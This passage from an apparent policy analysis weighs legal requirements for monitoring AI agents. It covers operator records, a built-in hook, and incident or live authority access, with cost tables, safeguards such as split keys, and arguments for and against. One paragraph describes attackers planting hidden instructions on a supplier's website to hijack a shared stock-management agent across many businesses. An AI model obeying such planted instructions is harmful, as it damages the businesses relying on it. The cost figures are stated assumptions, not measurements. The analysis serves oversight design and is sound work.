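| Access after an incident | 60% | 12% | €36m | 1% × €300m = €3m | €12m | +€21m |
| Live access | 25% | 40% | €50m | 2% × €2,000m = €40m | €40m | −€30m |

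For operator records, the benefit is €500m × 0.60 × 0.10 = €30m. Records have wide coverage but avert little of what they cover, because they mostly help people recover money and prevent a repeat. The hook averts more of what it covers but misses traffic that takes another route. The three positive results are too close to rank on made-up numbers, so it is more useful to change one assumption at a time and see whether the order changes.

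| Assumption | Operator records | Built-in hook | Access after an incident | Live access | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | +€18m | +€13.5m | +€21m | −€30m | Access after an incident |
| Harm is €100m, not €500m | −€6m | −€16.5m | −€7.8m | −€70m | Voluntary standard |
| Breaches are five times as likely | +€10m | −€2.5m | +€9m | −€190m | Operator records |
| Hook and live access cover 60% of harm, not 25% | +€18m | +€66m | +€21m | +€40m | Built-in hook |
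| Live access averts 90% of covered harm, not 40% | +€18m | +€13.5m | +€21m | +€32.5m | Live access |

Whether to require anything at all depends mostly on the amount of harm. With these figures, no requirement is worth its cost if harm is below €200 million a year, and live access is only worth it if harm is at least €800 million a year. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the actual harm, partly because companies don't have to report ordinary mistakes.

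The hook's effectiveness depends mostly on its coverage. A hook in MCP or A2A alone might resemble the 25% case. A hook in the agent's own program that checked every tool call, regardless of which protocol carried it, would be closer to 60% and would easily beat the alternatives. But that assumes operators switch it on, which the law as defined here wouldn't require.

Live access looks worthwhile only if an authority can prevent most of the harm it detects. It breaks even at 64% and overtakes access after an incident at about 81%. Chan's *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?* describes a case where that much prevention might be possible. Several businesses use the same company's agent to manage stock, and an attacker plants hidden instructions on a supplier's website that hijack the agent at every business. No single business could see the whole attack,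 so an outsider who could see it might prevent much of the harm.

A higher probability of breaches would favour options that leave data spread out. A higher probability is plausible, since PLANSPONSOR's *Advanced AI Sparks Cybersecurity Concerns* reported in April 2026 that advanced AI models had alarmed the SEC, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve. The formula also treats a 2% chance of losing €2 billion as equal to a certain loss of €40 million. This probably makes live access look better than it should, because simultaneous breaches may do extra damage.

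Running costs are the easiest figure to underestimate. The first 2025 budget for the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) was about 4.4 times the SEC's original estimate. If the running costs of the four requirements exceeded their estimates by the same factor, none would pay for itself at €500 million of harm.

### What safeguards would each option need?

| Option | Main safeguards |
|---|---|
| Voluntary standard | A public design that researchers can test, and secure default settings |
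| Operator records | Encryption, a deletion date, and a copy that the agent can't reach |
| Built-in hook | No way for outsiders to switch it on, a log of changes to its settings, and an independent test before release |
| Access after an incident | A defined trigger, split keys, metadata before content, and a log of everything the assessor opens |
| Live access | All of these except the ban on outside activation, plus approval from outside the authority, a time limit, no power to alter messages, and published yearly audits |

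Encryption works well for stored records and adds little overhead. The hotel's gateway can encrypt each record with a public key when writing it, while the private key needed to read the records stays on another machine. An attacker who took over the gateway could copy new messages but couldn't read the records already stored.

Splitting the private key protects against insiders too. Software could divide the key into three parts, held by the hotel, an independent custodian and a court, with any two parts able to open the records. The hotel couldn't open the sealed records alone or block an investigation by refusing to help, because the custodian and the court could open them together. This suits a sealed copy that people rarely need. The hotel would still want a readable log for its accounts, and a thief could steal that log. Split keys don't suit live access, because an authority that reads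 messages all day needs a working key all day.

The CAT shows how metadata by default can work. Regulators search trades under a coded identifier and request a name only when they have a reason. An assessor of agents could start with tool names, times and amounts, and ask for the content of particular messages later. Such metadata also needs protection, as the FBI breach showed.

Only the operator should be able to change a message, since an outsider who needs evidence can use a copy. The published audits should cover use, breaches and cost, so lawmakers can replace the invented figures above with real ones.

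### What can supporters and opponents reply?

Opponents of any mandate can point out that companies already have good reasons to monitor their agents. Chan argues that businesses will build most of the necessary tools because customers prefer agents they can control. For now, Chan argues, governments should mainly watch for problems. Chan makes an exception for risks that spread across many companies, because customers rarely choose one product over another because of such risks.

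Supporters of a mandate can use two of Chan's examples to argue that waiting for evidence may mean waiting for a disaster. The US created a council to watch for risks across its financial system only after the 2008 crisis, and the SEC standardised circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too sharply, only after the 1987 crash. Opponents can answer that acting early does not guarantee a good system, and that the CAT took 14 years from proposal to completion.

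Operator records may go unread, as they did for weeks or months in several of the 2026 incidents. Supporters can answer that people keep better records, and read them sooner, when an outsider may ask for them. Records would also give courts a starting point for tracing which person or company is liable for an agent's actions. Blycha and colleagues, who want much more than logs, warn that ordinary legal processes will struggle to do this.

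Supporters of a built-in hook can argue that if thousands of operators log however they like, nobody will be able to combine the records. The SEC had this problem before the CAT and solved it by specifying what firms must report, without having to put a monitoring point in FIX. A law on agents could likewise require a shared task identifier and accurate clocks without changing the protocols.

The best argument for live access is speed. Agents can do a lot of damage in an hour, and some of it will be visible only to someone with data from many companies. Reid and colleagues describe gaps in coordination that neither single organisations nor voluntary groups can close. Opponents can reply that financial markets handle emergencies without a regulator reading every order live. Exchanges run their own circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically. Chan suggests something similar for agents,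 along with pooled, anonymised data from different companies.

Supporters can fairly reply that a circuit breaker works because trades in a share pass through a few exchanges, whereas agents' messages don't pass through any similar central point. Payment companies may be the nearest equivalent. They could pause suspicious payments by agents across thousands of customers without giving an authority access to anyone's messages, but this wouldn't stop an agent from leaking data or deleting files.
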